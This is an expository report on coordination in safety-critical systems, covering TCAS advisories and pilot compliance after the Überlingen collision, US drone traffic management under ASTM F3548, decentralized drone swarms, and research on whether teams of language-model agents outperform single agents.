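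The controller also needs to know when to stop giving instructions. Under ICAO rules already in force in 2002, once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. Responsibility returns in one of two ways:

1. The crew reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance, and the controller acknowledges the report.
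2. The crew reports that it is returning to its clearance, the controller acknowledges this and issues a different clearance, and the crew acknowledges that.

The controller's responsibility for keeping aircraft apart lapses without any message, although both sides must confirm its return. At Überlingen, it lapsed when the Boeing's captain began to follow the advisory, within about two seconds. The controller did not know this, and five seconds later he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. A separate rule barred controllers from altering an aircraft's path during an advisory, but it took effect only when a pilot reported one. For about 21 seconds, therefore, the controller was no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft but was still permitted to instruct them. This gap was contrary to ICAO's own principle that nobody should be in doubt about who the separator is.

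Sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens would shorten the delay before controllers learn of them. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop this, and some control centres have since introduced it. It would have helped only slightly at Überlingen with the radar of the time. The display updated about four seconds after the advisories, which would have left the controller about three seconds to notice them before he repeated his instruction. If he had noticed them, he might not have repeated it, and the BFU thought the repetition confirmed the Tupolev crew in their decision to descend. But he had given the first instruction before there was any advisory to display.

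### How often crews do not comply

A rule of precedence works only if crews follow it. A radar near Boston had been recording advisories and the aircraft's movements since 1994. Zeitlin and colleagues reported that most pilots there failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the wrong direction. The recordings show that the Tupolev's crew was far from unusual, but many of them predate the present rule, so they cannot show how well crews follow it now.

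To estimate how often this leads to an Überlingen-like event between two aircraft with TCAS, the European members of the team used data from one large airline. It had experienced two such events in 14 months, at 30,190 flight hours a month. The calculation has three steps:

- 2 / (14 × 30,190) = 4.7 events per million flight hours
- 4.7 × 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe = about 59 events a year
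- 59 × 0.0046, the estimated chance that an event ends in a collision = 0.27 collisions a year

That is roughly one collision every four years, more than ICAO's safety target allowed. The 14 months ended on 31 May 2002, a month before the Überlingen collision.

The estimate rests on only two events, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.57 to 17 events per million flight hours, or about 7 to 210 a year in Europe. Even if the estimated chance of a collision in each event is exactly right, the collision rate could be anywhere from one in 30 years to one every year. The estimate still justified changing the software, because even the low end is a serious risk for a fault that engineers can correct.

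Simulations show more directly how much protection a non-compliant crew removes. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with TCAS / probability of a near collision without TCAS

A near collision here means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The engineers estimated that about one in ten of these would be an actual collision. A risk ratio of 10 percent means that TCAS reduces the number of near collisions by 90 percent, counting any that it causes.

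Three teams calculated the ratio for encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, using different models of the traffic. CP112E in the last column is a proposed correction to the software:

| Traffic model and team | Both crews comply, version 7.0 | One crew ignores TCAS, version 7.0 | One crew ignores TCAS, CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traffic, MITRE | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| European traffic, Lincoln Laboratory | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
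| ICAO standard model, Lincoln Laboratory | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European traffic, European team | Not given | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| ICAO standard model, European team | Not given | 11.0% | 7.0% |

With TCAS version 7.0, one non-compliant crew makes a near collision about 4 times as likely in the American model, 12 times in Lincoln Laboratory's European runs and 42 times in its runs of the ICAO model. The crew that complies loses most of its protection. TCAS is still better than nothing in every row, because the complying crew's manoeuvre is often enough to prevent a near collision.

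The two teams that used the ICAO model got 42.2 and 11.0 percent for what looks like the same case, so the absolute figures depend heavily on how each team set up its simulation. The non-compliant pilots in these runs continued on their modeled flight paths, and only some of them happened to move against the advisory. The ratio would presumably be worse for encounters in which one crew does the opposite of its advisory.

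Slow responses to TCAS are also dangerous. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations, TCAS caused about 40 times as many near collisions when one crew ignored it as when both crews complied, and about 100 times as many when both responded slowly.

### CP112E and version 7.1

CP112E, short for Change Proposal 112 Enhanced, makes two changes to the reversal logic. First, a unit checks whether its own aircraft is moving in the direction of the advisory. If it is not, the unit bases its predictions on the aircraft's actual vertical speed instead of the pilot's expected compliance. This makes the unit more likely to choose the direction the aircraft is already going. Second, CP112E relaxes the requirement for vertical distance, so a unit can now reverse an advisory when two aircraft are descending side by side.

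At Überlingen, the Tupolev's unit would have detected the descent and could have reversed its advisory to match, which would have changed the Boeing's advisory to a climb. EUROCONTROL simulated the accident with an earlier form of the proposal, which engineers had developed before the collision, and found that it would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal.

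In a model made up of encounters of this type, CP112E reduced near collisions by 46 percent in Lincoln Laboratory's runs, and the European team's risk ratio fell from 15.9 to 7.2 percent. The reduction was only about 24 percent at low altitude, where advisories come later and a unit has little time to detect that its pilot is not complying. It was only about 10 percent when pilots responded slowly.

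The correction also makes a unit sometimes reverse its advice when it should have waited, because the unit allows for pilots who don't comply. Lincoln Laboratory compared the collisions that each version would cause and the other would prevent. It found that version 7.0 was slightly safer if crews complied more than about 99 percent of the time, but CP112E quickly became much safer as compliance fell below that. The Boston recordings showed that real pilots complied far less often.

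CP112E became part of TCAS version 7.1, which European rules required on existing airliners from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Some pilots had responded to the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by changing their vertical speed the wrong way, and version 7.1 also replaced that advisory with "Level off, level off".

Automating the response can also improve compliance. In 2009, Airbus introduced an autopilot mode on the A380 that flies the advisory unless the crew intervenes. This should remove most late and weak responses. But a crew that trusts the controller more than the advisory can still disconnect the autopilot, so the rule of precedence remains necessary.

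### Should pilots keep any discretion?

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin was one of the critics who thought the problem went beyond disobedient pilots. In *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, he argues that the accident exposed many problems in the design and use of TCAS. Soon after the collision, he suggested that the Tupolev's crew might have believed there was a third aircraft that TCAS could not detect, because the controller had reported traffic ahead to the right while their display showed the Boeing ahead to the left.

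Ladkin thinks the BFU's report confirmed this. The report does confirm the controller's error, and it describes the instructor searching the wrong side of the sky. But it says only that the crew were misled and distracted, which is a weaker claim than saying they believed in a third aircraft. The controller gave the wrong position 17 seconds after the advisory, when the crew had already chosen to descend, so the error could only have helped to keep them descending.

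Ladkin's scenario is harder to dismiss as an argument about the rule. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but a controller may know about one. A crew that receives contradictory instructions cannot tell whether the controller is unaware of the advisory or knows about an aircraft that TCAS has not detected. If there is a third aircraft, a crew that always follows TCAS could fly into it. The risk ratios do not cover this possibility because they come from encounters between two aircraft. An airliner also carries only one TCAS computer, with no second unit to check it, which is another reason to leave the final decision to a person.

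The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that in this situation they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. Some rules at the time, including Germany's, allowed pilots to disregard an advisory if they had the other aircraft in sight and judged that they did not need to change course. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but at night and at high altitude, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots, neither crew could judge the other's height by eye until the last few seconds. Pilots also have only seconds to decide, and if each crew uses its own judgement, their decisions may be incompatible.

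Pilots can keep some discretion without repeating Überlingen, because refusing an advisory is much less dangerous than manoeuvring against it. At cruising altitude, a response from one crew is normally enough to avoid a collision. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the standard response would have taken the Boeing about 700 feet below it. The present rule reflects this difference by letting a crew decline an advisory when following it would endanger the aircraft, while still banning manoeuvres in the opposite sense. The ban protects the other crew, who cannot know what the first crew has decided.

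## Drone traffic: competing operators with shared plans and rules

Delivery drones mostly fly at or below 400 feet, where controllers generally do not separate traffic and TCAS gives no resolution advisories. Several companies now fly them over the same American suburbs, out of sight of any pilot. Their system falls between central control and free flight. Each company plans its own flights, but before take-off it must check what its rivals have planned nearby and keep clear of those plans.

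The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes a network in which automated systems exchange information, without voice contact between pilots and controllers. The FAA sets limits on where and when drones may fly, and operators manage their own flights within them. The technical rules come from F3548, a standard from ASTM International. In this system, two plans conflict when they overlap in both space and time.

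### One flight, step by step

Each operator uses a service supplier, a program that files plans and exchanges them with other suppliers. Some operators run their own and others buy the service. Melton (2025), in *InterUSS Streaming*, describes how the drone company DroneUp turns a route into a plan that other suppliers can read. Under the standard, a flight goes through these steps:

1. The supplier converts the route into volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and an end time. One flight may need many of them.
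2. It asks a shared discovery service who else has plans in that area at that time. The reply lists the plans and the suppliers that manage them.
3. It contacts those suppliers directly for the exact volumes. Each plan comes with a key, a code that changes whenever the plan does.
4. It compares the volumes. If its own plan overlaps one of equal or higher priority, it changes the route or the time, or tells its operator that the flight cannot go ahead.
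5. It files the plan with the discovery service, together with the keys of all the other plans in the area.
6. It checks for conflicts again before activating the plan for take-off, and before making any change. When the flight is over, it removes the plan.

The keys prevent two suppliers from reserving the same airspace at once. Suppose suppliers A and B both look up an empty area at noon and plan to cross it at 12:10. A's filing arrives first, so the discovery service accepts it. B's filing then lacks the key to A's plan, so the service must refuse it and return the plan B missed. B then fetches A's volumes and plans around them. InterUSS, the open-source project that maintains the discovery software, tests this case.

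The discovery service checks that the newcomer has seen the current plans, but not whether two flights are too close. The newcomer's supplier has to find any conflict and act on it. A supplier with badly written software could collect every key and still file a conflicting plan, so the arrangement depends on testing suppliers before they join.

An aircraft already in the air needs more freedom to change its plan. Under the requirements in Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft product document at DroneUp, a supplier may not change an active plan in a way that conflicts with a higher-priority plan unless the conflict already existed when the change began. Without this exception, a drone already in conflict might be unable to file a change that would only partly resolve the conflict.

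### What is common and what is private

| Part | Shared by everyone | Left to each company |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An index of which suppliers have plans in each area | The full plan, until another supplier needs it |
| Format | Volumes, keys and messages | How to choose a route |
| Priority | Two levels, and a committee that considers requests for the higher one | Which of its own flights to send first |
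| Identity | Credentials that every supplier must present | Customers and orders |
| Approval | A governance agreement, a test suite and FAA review | Aircraft, software and prices |

The discovery service holds little commercial information. It represents airspace as cells on a flat grid and records the operations in each cell and how to contact their suppliers (Rios, 2024, *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, NASA). Suppliers do see the details of rivals' nearby flights, but Lamprecht quotes a rule requiring them to delete this data within 45 days unless the authorities need it for longer.

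The companies wrote many of the shared rules themselves. ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), which the US government submitted, says the industry adapted an international template into a governance agreement and set up an operational and a technical committee. Every supplier that signs the agreement has a representative on the committees, and the FAA and NASA send observers. The FAA separately reviews each supplier and, if satisfied, issues a letter of acceptance. Operators can then count the supplier's service as protection against collisions between drones when they apply for permission to fly.

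Maintaining these common rules takes time. Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on* that each update to the governance framework takes ninety days. New suppliers have sixty days to finish joining, with an automatic thirty-day extension, but some still could not finish. Some newcomers had no aviation background or interpreted the concept differently, so the founders had to keep revising the framework.

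### Shared airspace in the United States

The FAA tested the standard with industry between July 2022 and April 2023, according to the agency's *UFT Final Report*. The first operational flights coordinated this way took place in Texas on 25 June 2024. By June 2025, twelve suppliers had signed the governance agreement, and those with FAA letters were also working in Arkansas, New York, North Carolina and Utah.

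The best figures cover two rivals near Dallas, the food delivery company Flytrex and Wing, owned by Google's parent company. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a Flytrex press release, reports about 8,000 deliveries by the two companies in overlapping airspace in January and February of that year. In one of the two areas where they overlap, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex reports "zero airspace conflicts".

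That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. When suppliers refuse conflicting plans, the accepted plans will have no conflicts if the software works. The figure therefore shows that the software worked in daily commercial use, but it does not measure how close the drones came to each other or how well they followed their plans. Even if it did count dangerous encounters, 8,000 flights without one would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below about one in 2,700 flights.

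Butterworth-Hayes found no major safety incidents in the programme's first year. In some cases, the system of a supplier still trying to qualify broke down and prevented the authorisation of new flights elsewhere on the network. Industry participants described these failures as very rare and quickly dealt with. The failures may have spread because a supplier that stops responding cannot give its neighbours the keys they need to file plans near its flights.

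Sharing plans does not help drones avoid fixed obstacles. In November 2026 an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). The FAA and the NTSB were investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

The arrangement also provides only one of ICAO's three layers, planning, and ASTM (2022) limits the safety case for F3548 to that layer. In September 2025, the US government still listed as future work the monitoring service that would alert suppliers when a nearby drone left its plan. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson disagree about how much to rely on planning ahead and how much on avoiding other aircraft in flight.

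### Crewed aircraft and the law

Helicopters and light aircraft also fly at these heights, and their pilots do not file volumes with the discovery service. The FAA therefore requires every drone operator to have a separate way to avoid crewed aircraft, such as observers on the ground or detection equipment.

Under the current US rules, Part 107, most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make such flights routine. The proposal would also regulate the companies that provide supporting services, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*. The final rule was due on 7 December 2026, but on 3 December it was still under review at the White House budget office, where it had been since July, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches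 December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

Right of way is the most contentious part of the proposal. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. This would not apply around airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace of busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. The rule would give pilots a reason to buy a transmitter, and a drone can much more easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. But pilots can give way only to drones they can see or otherwise detect, and a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

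The European Union already regulates shared drone airspace, which it calls U-space, under Implementing Regulation 2021/664. The regulation has applied since January 2023 in areas that member states designate. Drone operators there must use a certified provider for identification, information about airspace limits, flight authorisation and traffic information. Crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control must make their position known electronically, whereas the American proposal would let many of them fly without doing so if they give way to drones.

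Butterworth-Hayes calls the European design centralised, unlike the American one. The head of ANRA, a supplier, told him that certification is harder in Europe and that there will probably be fewer suppliers there. The technology may still converge. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* notes that European guidance names F3548 as a possible way to comply.

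### First come, first served

When two plans of equal priority conflict, the one filed first stands and the later one has to change. The American system enforces this order through its keys, and the European regulation requires it explicitly. Computers can apply the rule instantly, and nobody has to judge whose delivery matters more.

However, the rule rewards companies for reserving early and reserving more than they need. Suppose a drone takes three minutes to cross a corridor, but its operator reserves the corridor for an hour in case the order is late. The corridor is empty for 57 minutes, but a rival that files later must still go around it or wait. A company that carries laboratory samples on a timetable can file well ahead, while a company delivering hot meals may learn of a flight only minutes before take-off. If reservations are free, a company that keeps losing airspace to early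 filers has a strong incentive to file earlier, even for flights it may never make.

Flytrex's figures do not show how often each company had to change, delay or cancel a flight because of the other's plans. Testing fairness would require those numbers, because a system can have no conflicts while one operator does nearly all the yielding.

Priority levels let urgent flights override the usual order. Lamprecht's document says that DroneUp had to support two levels by 6 March 2026. A high-priority plan is allowed to conflict with a low-priority one, even if the low-priority flight is already in the air. The supplier then warns the operator of the low-priority flight, and the remote pilot still controls the drone. An operator that wants high priority must justify it to the operations committee, which stops companies from declaring every flight urgent. Since the committee's members come from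 the suppliers, rivals have a say in each other's requests. Partners had asked for a way to track how high-priority flights affected everyone else, but the monthly reporting form did not yet include one when Lamprecht wrote.

ASTM plans to add negotiation, pre-emption and "related fairness concepts" to the standard. Negotiation could help where filing order gives a poor result. For example, an operator that can easily wait two minutes might let a rival go first, perhaps in return for the same favour later. But negotiation would require more messages, and the suppliers would still need a rule for when they fail to agree.

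### When the discovery service is down

Without the discovery service, a supplier cannot find out who else has plans nearby or file its own. The designers reduced this risk by allowing several organisations to run synchronized copies, so a supplier can use any copy and get the same result. Rios also gives a commercial reason for the copies, to avoid having to "pick a winner" to host the service. But in September 2025, the US government still listed pooled copies as a capability it planned to add.

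Keeping several copies creates a problem if the connection between them fails. Suppose three organisations each host a copy, and one loses contact with the other two. If both sides keep accepting plans, two suppliers could reserve the same airspace without either knowing about the other's plan. If the isolated copy stops accepting plans, this conflict cannot occur, but the suppliers that depend on that copy cannot file plans. Database engineers call this a choice between consistency and availability. Rios names consistency as one of the three most important qualities for detecting conflicts, and the current software uses a database built to preserve it. With three copies, such a database keeps working as long as two can reach each other.

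An outage of the discovery service should therefore stop new flights before it endangers existing ones. Suppliers have already checked the plans of drones in the air against each other, and those plans remain compatible during the outage. This is a much milder failure than the loss of the broadcast channel in Blom and Bakker's simulations, where aircraft lost track of each other in flight. The danger would come from a drone that has to leave its plan during the outage, for example because its battery is low, since its supplier could not look up which flights are in the way.

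### Drones that coordinate without filing plans

Drones can also do without a discovery service and work out their paths as they fly. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, designed such a method for drones that can hover. Each drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination to its neighbours several times a second. Its computer then adds three velocities to get the one it should fly:

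v = v(repulsion) + v(friction) + v(self-drive)

Repulsion pushes drones apart when they are closer than a set distance R₀. Its strength is proportional to R₀ − d, where d is the distance between them. Friction reduces the difference in velocity between a drone and neighbours that might hit it, which damps the oscillations that repulsion can cause in a crowd.

Self-drive flies the drone to its destination and handles most of the collision avoidance. The computer starts with a velocity straight towards the destination. It looks for neighbours that the drone would approach too closely before arriving, and too fast to brake safely. It picks a new velocity to avoid the most urgent one, keeping as much of the original motion as possible without speeding up or switching to the other side. It repeats this until no threat remains. The method belongs to the same family as the velocity obstacles in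 A3's tactical layer.

If two drones need the same landing spot, the closer one goes first and the other queues, so reserving early doesn't improve a drone's place in the queue. A3 also gave priority to the aircraft nearer its destination.

### From 100 drones to 5,000

In the main simulation, 100 drones flew at the same height, at up to 8 metres a second, between random points on the edges of a square 275 metres wide. That is about 1,300 drones per square kilometre. Their average spacing was 27.5 metres, barely more than the 26.6 metres two drones need to stop when flying head-on. Almost two drones a second reached their destinations, twice as many as with the team's previous method. The simulation included sensor noise and delays, and any approach within 3 metres counted as a collision. With the new method, the collision risk was about 2,500 times lower than when drones ignored each other.

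The team then raised the number of drones to 5,000 at the same density. The drones made progress just as quickly, and each computer's workload did not grow, because it considers only nearby drones. But with 50 times as many drones, there were about 270 times as many collisions. Balázs and colleagues call this slightly more than proportional, although it means that each drone collided more than five times as often.

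The method also handled mixed traffic in simulation, where thirty drones with speeds from 2 to 32 metres a second resolved their conflicts smoothly. To give one drone priority over another, the team let it plan to pass about 5 metres away instead of the usual 12, while the other still planned for 12. When every drone had a different rank, the highest-ranked flew more directly and the lowest-ranked lost speed.

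Separating drones by direction of travel into three heights let more traffic through in crowded conditions. Going from three heights to five helped less, because all the destinations were still at one height and drones queued there. Hoekstra's colleagues also had the most trouble where aircraft had to merge to land.

The team then flew 100 real drones inside a circle 250 metres across, at two heights, and none collided. In the 400 seconds the team analysed, the drones came within 3 metres of each other a few times but never closer than 1.5 metres. They moved towards their destinations at an average of 3.57 metres a second, against 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings, so the simulator predicted the flow of traffic well. The usable logs, from 97 drones, cover about 11 flight hours, which is far too few to estimate a collision rate. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone repeating the experiment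 to use a larger avoidance distance.

### What the drones assume about each other

The method works without a discovery service but needs reliable broadcasts. In the flight test, reception began to weaken beyond about 80 metres. That range was enough for slow drones in an open field, but faster drones need a longer one because they travel farther before they can stop. The method also cannot detect obstacles that do not broadcast, such as buildings, cables or birds.

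It also assumes honesty. One team owned and programmed all 100 drones, and the paper describes their behaviour as altruistic, with benefits for everyone "as long as the common rules are followed by everyone". Rival companies would have reasons to break those rules. Priority is only a smaller avoidance distance in a drone's own software, so a company could give its drones priority by cutting that distance from 12 metres to 5. Its drones would fly more direct routes, while drones still keeping to 12 metres made the detours. If every company did the same, drones would plan to pass 5 metres apart and nobody would have priority. Under F3548, an operator that reserves too much airspace at least leaves a record that its rivals can complain about. To catch a shortened avoidance distance, someone would have to inspect the software or analyse many flights.

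## Language-model teams with and without a coordinator

Balázs and colleagues could fly 100 drones without a coordinator partly because every drone ran the same short program. Language-model agents share no such program and coordinate mostly in ordinary sentences. Two research groups have measured how teams of these agents perform with and without a coordinator.

### One agent against four kinds of team

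Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks, prompts and tools to single agents and to teams. Their first version, from December 2025, covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and a revision in April 2026 added two more benchmarks. That makes 260 configurations, each of them one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. There were five arrangements:

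- A single agent worked alone.
- In an independent team, three agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers.
- A centralized team had an orchestrator and three other agents, and worked for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents exchanged messages for three rounds and then voted on an answer.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its agents could also message each other directly.

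The results depended heavily on the task. The last three columns give the change relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | Single agent succeeds | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

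On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. On web browsing, decentralized teams raised it from 31.8 to 34.7 percent, a relative gain of 9.2 percent but only about three more tasks in a hundred. The two added benchmarks, on software repair and command-line work, used only 20 tasks each, so each result on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

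To explain the differences, Kim and colleagues examined the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their work. Agents can divide a financial question, with one studying a company's revenue while another studies its costs. They can't divide the Minecraft puzzles this way, because each move changes the materials available for the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which all of them could already see, and only the third did any crafting.

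### Reading the decentralized figures

Kim and colleagues also measured how the teams worked:

| Measure | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0 | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
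| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Error factor | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Overhead is the number of extra turns as a percentage of the single agent's turns. Redundancy measures how similar the agents' outputs were, where 1 means identical. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to the single agent. For decentralized teams, this is 0.477 / 3.6, or about 0.13. The error factor estimates how much mistakes multiplied in the traces, with the single agent set at 1.

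On average, a decentralized team succeeded about as often as a single agent or a centralized team, but it took 3.6 times as many turns as the single agent. Larger teams would take far more turns. On the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, a team of ten needs about 157 turns for work that takes one agent 7.

The orchestrator made more difference to the mistakes agents made along the way. Single agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 percent, depending on the setting. The rate was 24.1 percent in independent teams, 11.2 percent in decentralized teams and 8.3 percent in centralized teams, so discussion among peers caught most of what an orchestrator caught. Working together also created a new kind of mistake, in which agents misread each other's messages or clashed over who would do what. These mistakes occurred at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralized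 teams, 3.2 percent in decentralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

### Why checking matters

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a small model of how errors build up in a team. Suppose n agents each do a different part of a job, and each part is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. If one wrong part spoils the whole, the probability of a flawed result is:

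1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten agents that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Now add a checker that catches a fraction d of the errors:

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If the checker catches three quarters of the errors, each part is wrong 1.25 percent of the time after checking, and the result is flawed about 12 percent of the time.

A real checker may do worse, because the formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. If the checker and the workers are copies of one model, they may have the same blind spots, much as identical separation computers on two aircraft could share a programming error. If half of the workers' errors are undetectable to the checker and it catches three quarters of the rest, it catches 37.5 percent overall, and the result is flawed about 27 percent of the time.

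The model applies to teams that divide a job. If several agents instead answer the same question and the majority decides, the others can outvote an agent that makes a mistake. With three agents that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong at most about 0.7 percent of the time. Adding agents can therefore raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether the result needs all of them to be right or only most of them.

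### How errors can grow 17-fold among three agents

In Banu's model, n agents can make a flawed result at most n times as likely as one agent would. The ten unchecked agents above make it about eight times as likely. The independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested had only three agents each, yet their error factor was 17.2.

That figure cannot be a ratio of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time and 17 times that rate would exceed 100 percent. Based on the success rates, independent teams failed 63 percent of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and the other teams failed about as often as single agents.

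The first version of the paper caused the confusion by defining the factor as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. In the revision, Kim and colleagues separate errors in the final result from errors in the trace, and both 17.2 and 4.4 refer to errors in the trace. An agent that gets a number wrong early may use it in many later steps, so errors in a trace can presumably multiply faster than the number of agents.

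Banu warns against putting the two published figures into the model, because they are averages over very different tasks. Dividing 17.2 by 4.4 gives 3.9, which would mean that the orchestrator catches about 74 percent of rare errors, but the figures support only the ranking, in which errors spread furthest when nobody checks. In the statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues, the error factor had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66), although it appeared to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well.

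### A weak fit and one useful rule

Kim and colleagues used a 20-parameter equation to predict a configuration's success rate from these measures, the model's ability, and features of the task. On configurations not used to fit the equation, it explained about 37 percent of the variation (R² = 0.373), which is a weak fit.

The equation also can't show which measure matters. Each measure has one value per arrangement, reused for every benchmark. With only five arrangements, it is very hard to separate the effect of errors from that of overhead, or of anything else that differs between the arrangements.

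In an early analysis of four benchmarks, R² was 0.513, and each improvement in a model's ability seemed to bring a larger gain than the one before. Adding two more benchmarks weakened the fit, and that effect disappeared.

The finding that held up best is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45 percent. On the two added benchmarks, that threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations. It doesn't always hold, since decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9 percent of the time.

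The researchers later described their results more modestly. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, January 2026) announced "the first quantitative scaling principles for AI agent systems". The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

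### Better teamwork or more information?

The large gain on financial analysis may have little to do with teamwork, because a team that runs more searches than a single agent has more information when it answers. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, argue that added agents help only if they bring in new information, lose less information on the way to the decision, or provide a check that doesn't repeat earlier work. A comparison that changes both how the agents are organized and what information they have can't show which change caused the gain.

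They prove that if no new information arrives, no team can do better than one ideal decision maker who has all of the team's information. The last agent in the team decides using messages that earlier agents produced from the original evidence, perhaps with some randomness. An ideal decision maker with the same evidence could produce the same messages and make the same choice, so it can always at least match the team. It will often do better, because messages leave out some of the evidence.

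Language models are not ideal decision makers, so in practice a team can still beat a single agent. For example, a second agent may notice something in a document that the first overlooked. But builders can still use the theorem to check whether each agent they add brings new evidence. A reviewer gains new evidence by running a program and seeing a test fail, but not by just rereading the code.

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, but the teams could use them more. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds and three steps each). They state that all arrangements had the same limit on tokens, the small units of text a model processes, but they also report that single agents achieved 2.8 times as many successes per token as decentralized teams. Since both succeeded about equally often, the teams must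 have used far more tokens.

On financial questions, additional steps can find more documents. In the Minecraft puzzles, every agent could already see the inventory, so there was little left to find, and every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Both results would be expected if information mattered more than how the agents were organized.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five arrangements by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets that had closed after the model's training ended. They switched off web search to try to hold information fixed across the arrangements. No difference between any two was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. A hundred questions may be too few to detect modest differences, and forecasting doesn't involve shared files that agents can overwrite. Still, they found no sign of gains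 as large as those on financial analysis.

### How much faster a team can be

A team that is no more accurate than one agent can still be worth having if it finishes sooner. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the speed of teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team completed twenty programming subtasks that together formed a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, or a drawing in code. The researchers varied how many subtasks depended on others.

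Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speedup:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of workers. Adding workers shortens only the parallel share. If 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, five agents can finish at most 1 / (0.1 + 0.18) = 3.6 times as fast as one, and even an unlimited number can't exceed 10 times. If only half can run in parallel, five agents can finish at most 1.7 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can exceed 2 times.

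In the first experiment, the researchers assigned every subtask in advance. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel jobs, they generally fell short of the limit. In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and messaged each other about them.

Across all runs, the median speedup was 1.36 when subtasks were assigned and 0.88 when the agents chose their own. A speedup of 0.88 means the team took about 14 percent longer than one agent working alone. On serial jobs, teams with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, for a speedup of 1.13. In teams that chose their own subtasks, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

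### Overwritten files and idle rounds

When the agents chose their own subtasks, they got in each other's way in three ways:

- Two or more agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent started a subtask before anyone had finished the work it depended on.

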